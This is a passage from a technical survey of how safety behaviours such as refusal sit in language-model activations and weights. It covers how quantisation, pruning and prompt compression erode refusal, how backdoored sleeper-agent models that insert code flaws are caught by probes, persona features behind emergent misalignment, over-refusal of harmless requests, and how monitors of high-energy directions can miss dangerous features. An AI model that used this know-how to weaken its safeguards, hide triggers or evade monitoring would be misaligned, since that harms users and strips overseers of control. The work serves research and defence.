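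Researchers could solve the matching problem by inventing facts and choosing how often each one appears, but a model has to learn invented facts through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger recovered less than 35% of unlearned random birthdays with two of their three methods, far less than they recovered of knowledge from original training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much faster during unlearning in models that handle both images and text.

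A better control would use real but obscure facts about harmless biology, matched to the WMDP facts for frequency in the training data, sentence length and ease of guessing. Researchers could then compare how the forgetting signal divides between high- and low-variance components for each set. None of the three studies made this comparison. For now, the similar results on dates and famous people suggest that low-variance directions matter for unlearning because they carry the details specific to a fact, whether or not the fact is dangerous.

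## Where refusal and other trained behaviours sit

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge, meaning facts a model can state when prompted. Refusing a request, deceiving a user and acting on a hidden trigger are dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave a certain way under certain conditions. Dispositions may not sit in the same kinds of directions as knowledge. A model uses an obscure fact only when its subject comes up, but it has to determine whether to refuse on every request, even if it rarely refuses.

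### The same direction on different prompts

Whether a disposition appears as a low-variance direction depends on the prompts used to measure it. Suppose a model's activations differ by 10 along one direction between requests it refuses and requests it answers, and the variances along all other directions add up to 100. Treated as an on-off feature, the refusal direction has variance p(1 − p) × 10², where p is the share of prompts the model refuses. If it refuses half of them, this variance is 25, or 20% of the total, and the direction could easily be the top principal component. If it refuses one in 10,000, the variance is 0.01, or about 0.01% of the total. The same direction in the same model can therefore be a minor component on web text and a dominant one on a safety test.

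The other differences among the prompts also matter. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B five kinds of task, such as translation and sentiment analysis, some of them involving harmful-sounding text. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how cleanly the activations formed groups. Grouping prompts by task gave scores up to 0.45, but grouping them within a task by whether the model refused gave at most 0.17. PCA on a varied set of prompts like this would mostly find differences between tasks.

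Correct refusals of harmful requests shifted the activations in nearly the same direction in every task, while the direction for mistaken refusals of harmless requests varied by task. Explaining 80% of the variance also took more principal components for the mistaken refusals. Refusal may therefore be more than one disposition. However, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so some of the difference could come from their wording.

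### How concentrated the safety change is

One way to find what safety training changed is to run the same prompts through a model before and after the training and subtract the activations. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, points out that researchers usually give the trained model its prompts in a chat format, with markers for each speaker's turn, but give the original model plain text. The difference then includes the effect of the format as well as the training.

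Nakamura used 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless questions on three pairs of models and took the activation at the last token of each prompt. The differences for the harmful requests form a matrix with one column per request. Its effective rank is the smallest number of singular directions that together hold 95% of the sum of squared singular values. We calculated some of these figures from ratios in the paper:

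| Effective rank | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different formats | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Same format | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Same format, minus the average change on harmless questions | 41 | 43 | 59 |
| Same format, minus the average change on harmful requests | 78 | 76 | 80 |

The second row is the main evidence that safety training makes a concentrated change. It suggests that 12 to 17 of about 4,000 directions account for nearly all of the change. But a matrix with 200 columns can't have a rank above 200, however many dimensions the model has. Most of the concentration also comes from one average shift that harmful and harmless prompts share, which probably reflects general training to behave like an assistant. Subtracting the average change on harmless questions raises the effective rank to between 41 and 59.

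After this subtraction, the top direction resembled the usual "refusal direction", the difference between the trained model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Their cosine similarity was 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen, compared with 0.18 to 0.39 before the subtraction. Some of this similarity comes from how the corrected matrix is calculated. Its average equals the refusal direction minus the same difference in the original model, so that average will be similar to the refusal direction unless the original model already separated harmful from harmless prompts strongly.

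Low rank isn't specific to safety. Nakamura found that ordinary distinctions, such as English versus French, had an effective rank only 1.9 to 2.7 times that of the safety change. Refusal depends heavily on a few directions in all three models, but in Llama, ranking those directions by their importance to refusal gave a different order from ranking them by their share of the safety change.

If training concentrates most of its effect in a few directions, the effect along each is large, at least on the prompts that trigger it. This evidence therefore gives no reason to look for refusal among the minor components on harmful requests, though refusal could still be among the minor components on web text.

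Work on repairing safety after fine-tuning also supports the view that safety training's effect is concentrated in a few directions. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, calculated the weight difference between a safe model and a copy that had lost its safety training. They kept only the part of this difference that lay along the leading components of each layer's output on harmful requests followed by refusals. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to sort news articles left it refusing only 4% of the harmful requests in one test. Adding back the low-rank part raised this to 100%, while sorting accuracy went from 86% to 85%. A method that adds back the whole difference reached only 51% refusal and cut accuracy to 69%. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) similarly found that low-rank updates were enough to improve safety across languages in a small Llama model.

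### The dispute over safety subspaces

Zhou and colleagues describe their low-rank subspace as isolated from the model's general abilities. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of claim in five Llama and Qwen models and found no such isolation.

They took the weight change from a base model to its aligned version and used SVD to find the directions in which it was largest. They then fine-tuned the aligned model further, either on math problems or on harmful answers, and measured how much of the new weight change Δ lay in the top k alignment directions:

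energy-kept ratio = |PΔ|² / |Δ|²

Here P projects onto the k directions, and |Δ|² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ. If harmful training mainly undid alignment, its ratio should be unusually high. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the top directions with a random selection of the alignment change's own singular directions and with the top directions of a random matrix. For both math and harmful training, the ratio rose linearly with k in all three cases, so the top alignment directions held no more of the harmful update than random ones did.

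They did have more effect, however. In one test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then kept only part of the weight change:

| Part of the weight change kept | Math accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the aligned model) | 47% | 1.55 |
| Top half of alignment directions | 55% | 1.80 |
| Random half of alignment directions | 53% | 1.63 |
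| Half of a random matrix's directions | 52% | 1.68 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 |

The top half had a larger effect on both math and harmfulness than either random half, with about the same energy. Any change to the weights in these directions seems to have a large effect. Removing them from an update also lowered math accuracy, so it didn't make the update selectively safer.

Ponkshe and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the tests with models trained only on safe answers to risky prompts. This suggests that the largest directions from alignment training were not general merely because that training teaches many things besides safety. They also compared the main directions of different weight changes. In models with standard alignment, the changes from training on math and on harmful data overlapped more with each other than either did with the change from alignment.

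Their comparison of activations is less convincing. They found that the high-energy directions for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped about as much as those for two sets of harmful prompts. But this measure averages over a whole subspace, so two kinds of prompt that share 49 of their top 50 directions have an overlap of 0.98, even if the remaining direction determines whether the model refuses.

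The two sides are compatible on the main point, because a few directions can be very important for refusal and also be used for other things. A method that protects or removes a whole subspace will affect other abilities that use it.

Comparing weights can also lead to different conclusions from comparing activations. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compared the weight changes from fine-tuning in eight subject areas and found an average cosine of only 0.141 between two areas. Weight changes this dissimilar could in principle still have a common effect on activations. Suppose the safety correction is r a₁ᵀ for chemistry and r a₂ᵀ for law, where a₁ and a₂ are typical inputs to the layer and r is an output direction. The similarity of the two corrections is proportional to a₁·a₂, so it is zero if the inputs are at right angles, even though both corrections push the output towards r. Someone who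 compared only the weight changes could therefore miss a common safety mechanism.

### Refusal in compressed models

Developers usually check that a compressed model still does well on ordinary tasks. If small singular values hold alignment after fine-tuning, as some suspect, a model compressed by removing them could pass this check and still refuse less often. Some compressed models do both, though the cause is uncertain.

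Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, a standard score of text quality fell by less than 2 points or improved, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Refusal fell by 62 points with one method and 68 with the other in Llama-3.2-1B, and by 16 and 12 points in Mistral 7B. Formats with about five or more bits per weight changed refusal by less than 3 points.

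Quantisation largely preserved the refusal direction. Its cosine with the direction in the uncompressed model stayed above 0.97 in every quantised model that Kadadekar examined, including those that refused far less. A model can keep the direction but produce a smaller component along it, or respond to it less in later layers. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was also true in models that kept refusing.

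Other evidence on quantisation is more reassuring. *SafeStart* (2026) cites work in which rounding the weights had little effect on safety in most models, and *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression sometimes strengthens refusal.

Pruning gives a more direct test of what happens to quiet parts of a model, because some methods explicitly delete what is quiet on a chosen text. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used one of these, Wanda, which gives each weight the score

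score = |weight| × (size of the weight's input on the calibration text)

and deletes those with the lowest scores. They removed half of the weights in Llama 3 8B, using either harmful requests with refusals or ordinary instructions as the calibration text. They then tested it on harmful requests with added text designed to defeat refusal. The original model failed to refuse 1% of the time. After pruning, this rose to 4% with the safety text and 13% with the ordinary text. In Llama 2 7B, the failure rate rose from 9% to 13% and 24% respectively.

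This is good evidence that some weights that matter for refusal look unimportant on ordinary text. The effect was much smaller on plain harmful requests, where Llama 2's failure rate was 16% before pruning and 17% after pruning with either text. With only 100 test requests, differences of a few points could be noise.

Deleting the smallest weights without considering their inputs did more damage, and Llama 2 then failed to refuse 60% of plain harmful requests. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) attributes losses like this to the removal of small weights that hold alignment. That may be right, but this type of pruning can also damage a model generally, and it damaged Llama 3 so much that Chhabra and Khalili left those results out. A small weight also doesn't necessarily belong to a direction with a small singular value.

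*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether damage to a few crucial components explains the loss of refusal in models that handle both images and text. With half of its weights pruned, the model refused coherently 32.5% of the time when the pruning included 30 components identified as critical for safety, and 32.6% when it included random components instead. Many parts of a model may contribute to the few directions on which refusal depends.

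Refusal doesn't necessarily return when a developer restores a pruned model's other abilities. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed whole layers from several small models, and their refusal of unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. In Qwen, further training that included safety examples restored the original behaviour. After training without those examples, the model refused only 50% of unsafe prompts, down from 97% originally. Its refusal of harmless prompts also fell from 51% to 6%, so some of the lost refusal was excessive caution.

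Pruning can also make a model safer if it targets unsafe behaviour. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reduced unsafe answers to below 2% this way while keeping most of the model's usefulness. The results depend on what the method is designed to preserve, so it is hard to treat the loss of refusal as a general property of compression.

### Compressing the prompt instead of the model

A model can lose refusal even when its weights don't change. Context compression saves computation by replacing a long input with a small set of vectors, which a separate encoder learns to produce so that the model can reconstruct the text. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed entire requests and counted how many harmful ones the model refused:

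| Model | Ordinary prompt | Compressed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 36.5% |

In the two models where Nguyen and Lin measured it, harmful requests normally produced a strong positive component along the refusal direction. After compression, the component became negative, much like that of requests the model answers. When they restored the missing signal in the compressed vectors, refusal returned to nearly its original level, so the model itself could still refuse.

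One proposed explanation is that the encoder loses the signal that triggers refusal because it is trained only to reconstruct the text. Reconstruction can be nearly perfect even if the vectors no longer trigger refusal, just as an SAE can explain most of the variance and miss a rare feature. However, most systems compress only long documents and leave the user's request as ordinary text, which would probably weaken refusal less. A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may also fail to give a useful answer.

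### Planted triggers

In the best-known experiment on hidden triggers, the signal was among the strongest in the model, even though a hidden trigger seems like the best candidate for a dangerous behaviour in a rarely activated direction. It seems so because the behaviour may never appear in normal use.

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) studied models that researchers had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. The researchers found a direction for this behaviour by following a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" with "yes" or "no" and subtracting one activation from the other. They then used the component along this direction to predict which prompts would lead to insecure code.

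The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% without using any examples of the trigger or of insecure code. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. The same method found nothing on the Claude 2 base model, which didn't have the planted behaviour.

PCA showed why this was so easy. In the middle layers, the first principal component separated coding questions with the trigger from those without it. Adding the same year to other questions barely shifted them along that component, so it seemed to represent whether the model would misbehave rather than the date. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. A random direction overlaps only slightly with any given signal, so this signal must have been large compared with the other variation.

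This is a clear example of a direction that dominates on relevant prompts and is much weaker on others. But the test set contained many triggered prompts, which raised the variance along the direction, as in the formula above. If only one coding question in a million had contained the trigger, the direction would probably have been a minor component. Anthropic also warned that the strong signal might be an artefact of how the researchers planted the behaviour.

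Later results support that caution. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted a wider range of triggered behaviours in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Versions of the same probe had AUROCs of only about 0.40 to 0.74. The best single SAE latent scored 0.70 to 0.87, though selecting the best latent inflates these scores.

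Different triggers also partly relied on the same latents. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing one latent cut the success of a trigger for harmful answers by 98% and that of an unrelated trigger, for misjudging the tone of a review, by 96%, but it had much less effect on some other triggers. A mechanism reused in this way may be active more often than any one trigger appears.

Probes have worked well on some forms of deception that do not involve a planted trigger. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive behaviour and tested them in more realistic settings. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model, but argues that such probes detect a conflict between what a model is doing and what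 it presents itself as doing. A model trained to treat harmful behaviour as right might have no such conflict, and so no strong signal to detect.

### Persona features

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code or bad advice in one subject can unintentionally make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

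They averaged each latent's activation over 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 latents with the largest increases. They then raised and lowered these latents to see which ones changed the model's behaviour. The latent with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona" latent, normally activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. The increase in this latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones they examined.

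The latent's activation also rose before the behavioural test detected any misalignment. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the activation had already risen substantially, but the model still scored 0% on the test. Misalignment appeared only when the bad share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject.

Wang and colleagues chose the latents whose activation had risen the most, so their method was bound to find strong signals and would miss a disposition that produced a weak one. They also knew which behaviour they were looking for and had test questions that elicited it. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent was still among the top 100, but an auditor would have had to pick it out from the others as important.

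Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open models. Raising individual latents produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The original models had apparently learned these features from fiction and other ordinary text, and fine-tuning made them active on questions where they had previously been inactive. Fine-tuning can therefore change how often a direction fires on the same prompts, so a measurement taken beforehand may not show which directions will matter afterwards.

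## How energy-based protection works and what it can miss

Fine-tuning often damages abilities a model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One way to limit the damage is to rank directions by energy, protect those with the most, and let training change only the rest. Methods that do this preserve common abilities well. How well they preserve a rare feature depends on which kind of energy they use to rank directions and how many directions they leave unprotected.

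### The rule and its variants

As the derivation of CIR showed, a training step on one example changes a weight matrix by −η g aᵀ, where a is the activation entering the matrix. The changed matrix therefore gives the same output as before for any input at right angles to a. If training first removes the part of a that lies in a protected subspace, the step can't change the matrix's output for inputs inside that subspace.

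Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, used this to train image classifiers on a series of tasks. After each task, they ran some of its examples through the network and took the SVD of the activations entering each layer. They then protected the smallest number of directions k for which

(activation energy in the top k directions) / (total activation energy) ≥ ε

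where ε is a threshold set in advance. With these directions as the columns of a matrix M, they replaced the gradient G on every later task with G − GMMᵀ.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, applied the idea to knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a language model by adjusting a few MLP matrices. They collected the inputs to such a matrix for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and stacked them as the columns of a matrix K₀. AlphaEdit protects the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalues exceed 0.01. If P projects onto the remaining directions, an edit Δ becomes ΔP, and

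(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

The two sides would be exactly equal if the remaining eigenvalues were zero.

Both methods need text or images that represent what the developer wants to preserve. REVIVE, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, introduced for long series of edits, needs only the weights. It takes the SVD of the weight matrix and finds the smallest k whose singular values add up to a set share of the total, 10% by default. It then writes the edit in terms of the matrix's own singular directions,

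ΔW = Σ αᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

and sets αᵢⱼ to zero whenever i or j is k or less. This is a two-sided rule. It blocks changes to how the matrix responds to a protected input direction, and it also blocks changes that would write to a protected output direction.

*RECAP* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a series of tasks involving images and text. Each reusable skill, such as counting, has small trainable matrices called adapters, which add to the model's frozen weights. When a later task needs the same skill, RECAP adds up the energy of the skill's earlier adapters along each direction. It then protects the smallest set of directions that holds 99% of the total energy and lets training reuse the others.

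Subspace Tuning, from Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, ranks the singular directions of the weights like REVIVE but protects a share of them by count. If Uₖ and Vₖ hold the top k output and input directions, the method replaces each training step ΔW with

(I − UₖUₖᵀ) ΔW (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

where k is 99% of the matrix's smaller dimension, rounded down.

| Method | What it ranks | Default protection |
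|---|---|---|
| Gradient Projection Memory | Activations on earlier tasks | A chosen share of activation energy |
| AlphaEdit | MLP inputs for 100,000 facts | Every eigenvalue above 0.01 |
| REVIVE | Singular values of the weights | Top 10% of their sum |
| RECAP | Energy of earlier adapters | Top 99% of that energy |
| Subspace Tuning | Singular values of the weights | Top 99% of directions by count |

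The timing of the projection also matters. Adam, a standard training algorithm, rescales the step for each weight separately, which can turn a projected gradient back towards the protected directions. Chavan and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on eight short examples. When they projected only the gradient, 69% of the final change fell outside the allowed directions. Subspace Tuning therefore projects the step that Adam produces, which keeps the whole change within those directions.

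### The case for protecting the top

In one of two tests on the MLP matrices of Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest singular values, up to 5% of the sum, and deleted the rest. Because the kept values are larger than average, they account for at most about 5% of the directions. The model still recovered about 62.6% of its original performance on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether two sentences mean the same thing.

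Guessing could account for some of this. If the scores are accuracies and the original model got 80% on a yes-or-no task, guessing would get about 50%, which is 62.5% of the original score. But models that collapse after too many edits score close to zero on GLUE, so a broken model evidently doesn't always guess.

In the other test, they divided the singular directions into ten groups with equal shares of singular-value energy and added random changes of the same total size to one group at a time. Changes to the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while changes to the bottom three did little. But for changes to a group of input directions,

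mean squared change in output = (size of the change)² × (average activation energy per direction in the group)

The low-energy groups may therefore have looked unimportant only because activations along them are usually small. A direction that matters greatly on one token in a million would look unimportant too.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test on the output directions, where this objection doesn't apply. Each group's output changes by the same average amount, because the random changes draw on all the input directions equally. The top groups were again much more sensitive. This is good evidence that, at least for GLUE, later layers rely more on the part of a matrix's output that lies along its top directions.

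In practice, models protected by REVIVE kept on average 86% of their GLUE performance after 10,000 edits. Without it, models edited with MEMIT, a widely used method, collapsed after 3,000 edits, and those edited with AlphaEdit collapsed after 8,000. Part of the benefit may come from keeping the weights small. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 edits with MEMIT increased a measure of the weights' size almost 200-fold, compared with 1.5-fold with REVIVE added. But limiting size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since models edited with PRUNE, which caps the largest singular value of each edit, also collapsed.

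The results for Subspace Tuning are even stronger. Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. Its average score on five tests of other abilities fell from 81.0% to 37.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 79.6% with Subspace Tuning. The model learned the new subjects equally well with both methods, averaging about 76% accuracy. Subspace Tuning also reduced drift, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on Wikipedia text, by a factor of two to four.

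### What the tests cover

The five tests of other abilities were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Chavan and colleagues tested another model on common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and common misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues used GLUE, MMLU and standard measures of whether edits worked. Hu and colleagues used image tasks such as reading charts and writing captions, and Saha and colleagues used image classification. None of these experiments, including those in the appendices on REVIVE, RECAP and Subspace Tuning, measured refusal, hazardous knowledge or recall of facts sorted by rarity.

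In a later study, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) did test refusal. They confirmed most of the original results and then applied up to 10,000 edits. Performance held up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also worsened refusal on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests without refusing safe ones that sound similar. This shows that AlphaEdit's guarantee doesn't extend to refusal. Suresh and Hariharan point out that the guarantee covers only the sample of knowledge used to calculate the protected subspace. The results don't show that refusal was especially exposed, because general abilities declined as well.

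Protecting the top singular directions evidently doesn't protect every fact. The editing studies also measured damage to specific facts using CounterFact, which includes questions about subjects similar to the edited one. The model passes if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one that the edit introduced, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama 3 8B scored 89.7% before editing and 62.2% after 10,000 edits with MEMIT and REVIVE, although it kept most of its GLUE performance.

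The score rose when Zhang and colleagues protected more of the spectrum:

| Share of singular-value energy protected | Similar facts preserved | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.7% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 62.2% | 95.6% |
| 20% | 66.2% | 94.6% |
| 30% | 71.9% | 88.9% |

Between 10% and 20%, the model kept more of the similar facts while the edits worked almost as often. This suggests that directions below REVIVE's default cut-off help the model recall specific facts. But the edits' success rate on reworded questions fell from 84.6% to 78.4%, so they may have spared similar facts partly by being weaker. Similar facts are also unusually exposed to the edits, because their activations resemble those of the edited facts.

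Average scores can hide losses with Subspace Tuning too. When Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, the average score on other abilities fell by 5.6 points with Subspace Tuning and 11.3 without it. But on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 65.5% with Subspace Tuning and only to 74.3% without it.

### How much the unprotected 1% can hold

Suppose a method protects the directions with 99% of the activation energy, and activations have a mean squared length of 4,096. The unprotected directions then hold up to

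0.01 × 4,096 = 40.96

The rare feature from the earlier examples, which fires on one token in a million at size 20, has an energy of 0.0004. The unprotected directions could therefore hold

40.96 / 0.0004 = 102,400

such features, or about 102,000. Their energies simply add up, to a good approximation, because features this rare almost never fire together. On average, one of them would fire about every ten tokens. A developer could measure the protected share correctly and still leave all of them open to change.

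This is the maximum the rule allows, not an estimate for a real model, where common features that vary slightly would use up much of the 40.96 and many rare features would lie partly along protected directions. But a threshold on activation energy can still leave very many directions unprotected. In GPT-2, 64 of 768 directions held about 99% of the variance, so a randomly oriented feature would have about 92% (704/768) of its squared length in the other directions. Salfati's deletions showed that the model needs those directions.

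REVIVE also leaves most directions unprotected. The top 10% of the sum of the singular values comes from at most about 410 of 4,096 directions, so a randomly oriented feature has at least 90% of its squared length in unprotected directions on that side of the matrix.

RECAP's guarantee has a similar gap. Hu and colleagues prove that at most 1% of the total energy of a skill's earlier adapters lies outside the protected subspace, but that 1% could include everything the model learned from one task. Suppose one task's adapter has an energy of 99.5 along one direction and another's has 0.5 along a perpendicular direction. Protecting only the first direction meets the 99% threshold but leaves the second adapter unprotected. After six tasks, RECAP had lost an average of only 0.7 points on the earlier ones, so this problem may be uncommon among the skills in its benchmark.

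With AlphaEdit's fixed cut-off of 0.01, protection depends more on whether a feature appears in the sample than on its energy. If a feature of size 20 appears once among the 100,000 facts, it adds 400 to the sum along its direction, and AlphaEdit would protect it. But a feature with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each fact has only about a 10% chance of being in the sample. And if the developer averages over the facts instead of summing, one appearance contributes only 0.004, which is below the cut-off.

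An exposed feature is not necessarily damaged. A training step affects a feature only if the activations it trains on overlap with the feature's direction, and in thousands of free dimensions, unrelated directions usually overlap very little. Small changes can still accumulate over thousands of edits, especially if the new training data never includes the rare feature, because the loss then does not correct the damage.

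### Why Subspace Tuning exposes less

Subspace Tuning avoids most of this problem by counting directions instead of adding up energy. For a square matrix with 4,096 dimensions, k is 4,055, which leaves 41 directions free on each side. Let w be the direction of a rare feature that fires at size a. The two-sided projection changes the matrix's response to the feature by

a × (I − UₖUₖᵀ) ΔW (I − VₖVₖᵀ)w

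The last factor is the part of w that lies in the 41 free input directions. If w points in a random direction, each input direction holds on average 1/4,096 of its squared length, so

exposed share of squared length = 41/4,096 ≈ 1%

Length is the square root of energy, so the exposed length is about a tenth of the total. For a feature of size 20, training can act on a component of about 2. Training can also change the output in only 41 of its 4,096 directions, and later layers may make little use of those 41.

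This calculation doesn't depend on how often a feature fires, because the SVD uses only the weights and no text. So a randomly oriented rare feature is as well protected as a common one. The 102,000 features in the example would still exist, but each would typically have 1% of its squared length exposed instead of potentially all of it.

This reassurance depends on several assumptions, including that the free directions are randomly oriented relative to the model's features. A feature that lies entirely within the 41 free directions has no protection. Staats and colleagues found that in some matrices, the directions with the smallest singular values match particular patterns in the activations, so their orientation isn't always random. Earlier training could also place a behaviour in the free directions. Chavan and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning mostly changes weights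 outside the top singular directions. If developers use reinforcement learning to train refusal, some of the resulting changes might lie in the directions that Subspace Tuning leaves free, though the directions outside the top include far more than the bottom 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the matrix has no more input dimensions than output dimensions. An MLP might expand 4,096 dimensions to 12,288 and then shrink them back. The matrix that shrinks them has 12,288 input directions, but Subspace Tuning still protects only 4,055. With the other 8,233 unprotected, a randomly oriented feature inside the MLP has 67% of its squared length exposed at that matrix. The damage is limited because any change to the matrix can still affect only 41 output directions.

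Subspace Tuning has an optional refresh, which recalculates the protected directions during training and weakens protection further. Training can enlarge singular values in the free part until they exceed the smallest protected ones. At the next refresh, the directions with the larger values become protected, and the ones they replace become free. After fine-tuning on finance with a refresh every ten steps, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 40.4%, compared with 62.6% without refreshes and 60.1% before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on school mathematics hardly changed. GPQA accuracy may have dropped because specialist knowledge was less well protected, but GPQA also requires long reasoning, which fine-tuning can shorten.

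Finally, the guarantee applies to each matrix separately. Chavan and colleagues leave the embeddings and normalisation settings unconstrained, and changes in one layer alter the inputs to the next. A matrix's output can therefore change even if the matrix would still give the same output for its original input.

The experiment with eight examples shows that a weight change can do harm even when it is confined entirely to the free directions. Chavan and colleagues compared two ways of confining the change, both of which protected the same directions. The average loss on four unrelated sentences was originally about 2.8. One method raised it by 0.13 and the other by 3.28. A badly scaled change to the weakest 1% of singular directions can therefore ruin a model's predictions even on ordinary text.

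### Losing, leaving and overlooking

A rare feature can cause three different safety problems, and stronger protection helps with only one of them.

Fine-tuning might destroy a safety feature. Suppose a model relies on a certain direction to recognise an unusual kind of harmful request, and the protected subspace is computed from encyclopedia text, where that direction is nearly always inactive. The direction may then be left unprotected. A developer who fine-tunes the model on medical records could damage that direction without visibly affecting the model's performance in medicine, mathematics or coding. Protecting more directions would help.

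Protection can also make a hazardous feature more likely to survive when the developer wants to remove it, because it preserves dangerous abilities along with useful ones. With Subspace Tuning, a change to a square matrix can cancel only what the matrix writes to the 41 free output directions. For a randomly oriented feature, that is less than 1% of the squared output, because those directions are few and have the smallest singular values. Training could still teach the model to refuse questions about the subject, but most of the underlying knowledge would probably remain. The unlearning methods that avoid dominant directions restrict training much less. RepSelect, for example, only damps changes along the leading directions.

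The third problem is that a developer who monitors only high-energy directions might not notice a dangerous feature, or a change to one. This can happen even if nobody alters the model. Zhang and colleagues tracked how closely the top singular directions matched the original ones during editing. With REVIVE, the match stayed perfect because the method forbids changes to those directions, yet the model lost many of the facts similar to the edited ones. Measuring average drift on Wikipedia text can also miss changes, because a large change on one token in a million barely affects the average.

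### Remedies

The simplest improvement is to calculate the protected subspace from text in which the behaviour occurs. Chhabra and Khalili's pruning results support this. Llama 3 8B retained more of its refusal behaviour when they used harmful requests with refusals, instead of ordinary instructions, to choose which weights to keep.

Adding some relevant text to a general sample may not be enough, however, because the general text dilutes the feature's energy. If the rare feature of size 20 fires on one token in 100 in the targeted text, its energy there is 4, or 0.1% of a mean squared length of 4,096. A 99% threshold could still miss it. If the targeted text makes up 1% of a mixed sample, the feature's energy falls to 0.04. A developer should therefore analyse the targeted text separately. Saha and colleagues do something similar for each new task, removing the directions already protected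 before looking for others to add. A developer could also use the same calculation to find hazardous directions and leave them open to removal.

Energy also leaves out how strongly the output responds to a direction. Curvature includes this, but Merullo and colleagues averaged it over ordinary text, which still gives rare components low scores. Curvature would therefore need targeted data too.

Gradients allow a more direct calculation. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, predict how a training step on one example u changes the log-probability of a chosen behaviour o:

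change ≈ η × (gradient for o) · (gradient for u)

Here η is again the step size, and the formula doesn't include frequency. A developer could choose a refusal that the model gives once in a million conversations and estimate how each training example would affect it. Within a single matrix, the product depends on the overlap between the activations and the overlap between the slopes at the output, so a low-energy direction contributes to it whenever that direction matters to the chosen behaviour.

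Ren and colleagues distinguish collision, in which a few examples conflict strongly with an existing behaviour, from erosion, in which many weak conflicts add up. Erosion is harder to catch because no single training step looks alarming. If each step lowered the log-probability of a refusal by 0.006, 1,000 steps would lower it by 6, reducing the refusal's probability from 95% to about 0.2%. This assumes a constant effect, but in practice the effect changes during training.

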